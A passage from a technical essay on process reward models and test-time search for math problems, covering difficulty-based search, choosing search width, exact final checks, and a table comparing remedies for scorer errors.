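The scorer also remained reliable in reinforcement learning, unlike the ordinary PRM. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the conditional scorer as its only reward reached 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% when trained with the ordinary PRM. Phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" became more common as accuracy rose. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as growing self-reflection, but they counted phrases, not successful checks, so the scorer may also have rewarded the wording.

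### Searching less, and on the right problems

Snell and colleagues' results suggest searching only on harder problems, but they needed 2,048 samples per problem to measure difficulty. A program could estimate difficulty roughly with far fewer. It could sample eight complete solutions, accept an answer that at least six of them share, and search otherwise. If the generator solves a problem 80% of the time, this rule accepts the right answer about 80% of the time. If the generator solves it only 20% of the time, the rule almost never accepts the right answer, and the program usually goes on to search. The rule fails when the generator often repeats the same mistake. If it gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time, the rule accepts that answer 55% of the time.

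The scorer's training data matters as well as the difficulty of the problem. When Yu and colleagues left the hardest level of MATH out of their value model's training data, search's lead over sampling on that level, with one finished solution per problem, shrank from 7.0 points to 1.2. Developers should therefore use search mainly on problems that resemble the scorer's training data, and be more careful with search width elsewhere. Keeping more candidates offers some protection, but even when the team's verifiers kept 16 of 256 first steps, they discarded every viable one on a significant share of problems.

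A developer can choose the search width by running a trial on problems with known answers and widening the search until scores keep rising but accuracy doesn't, the warning sign described earlier. The developer should test every budget on the same problems, which makes small changes in accuracy easier to detect. If two budgets give different results on 50 problems out of 500, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a one-point fall could be chance and isn't a reason to stop widening.

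The PRM should have as little influence as possible on the final choice. The simplest alternative is a vote among separate subtrees. A second verifier also helps if it makes different mistakes, which is unlikely if it was trained on the same labels as the first. The best option is an exact check, such as running a program's tests or substituting an answer into the original equation. The theory of Rohatgi and colleagues supports this choice. With an exact check at the end, errors in the intermediate scores slow the search but don't distort the result.

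Where an exact check exists, it also makes sense to spend part of the budget on solutions sampled without the PRM. A program that produces 32 solutions could generate 16 by search and 16 by independent sampling. If the generator solves a problem 5% of the time, the 16 independent samples have a 56% chance of including a right answer, even if the search has discarded every viable partial solution.

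### Which errors each remedy addresses

A scorer's random errors differ from one candidate to the next, so keeping more candidates or combining several judgements reduces their effect. Systematic errors recur whenever the same kind of step appears, and the only ways to deal with them are to retrain the scorer, avoid choosing steps by its scores alone, or search less.

| Remedy | Random error | Systematic error | Largest test |
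|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin search | Yes, in the test with added noise | Only if similar texts share it and a sound rival scores nearly as well | 64 candidates, small generators, 1.5B PRM |
| Random backtracking | Yes, with an exact final check | Mild errors, or errors that later scores reveal | Toy problems and a 0.5B model |
| Adversarial training | Not directly | Mistakes that the opponent can invent | Generators up to 120B, but only five samples per step |
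| Conditional reward model | Not directly | Padding and late recoveries | 100 candidates, generators up to 8B |
| Trial-based width limit | Yes | Yes, if the trial problems expose it | Depends on the trial |
| Independent final check | Yes | Only if the check has different blind spots | Depends on the check |

Only adversarially trained PRMs have guided large generators, and those searches were too narrow to put much pressure on the PRM. The conditional reward model has the best evidence of holding up as the search widens, though only with small generators. The two methods change different parts of the training, so a developer could combine them and then add maximin search without retraining. A useful experiment would run the combination at search budgets up to 256, remove one part at a time, and count how many of the top-scored solutions are wrong.
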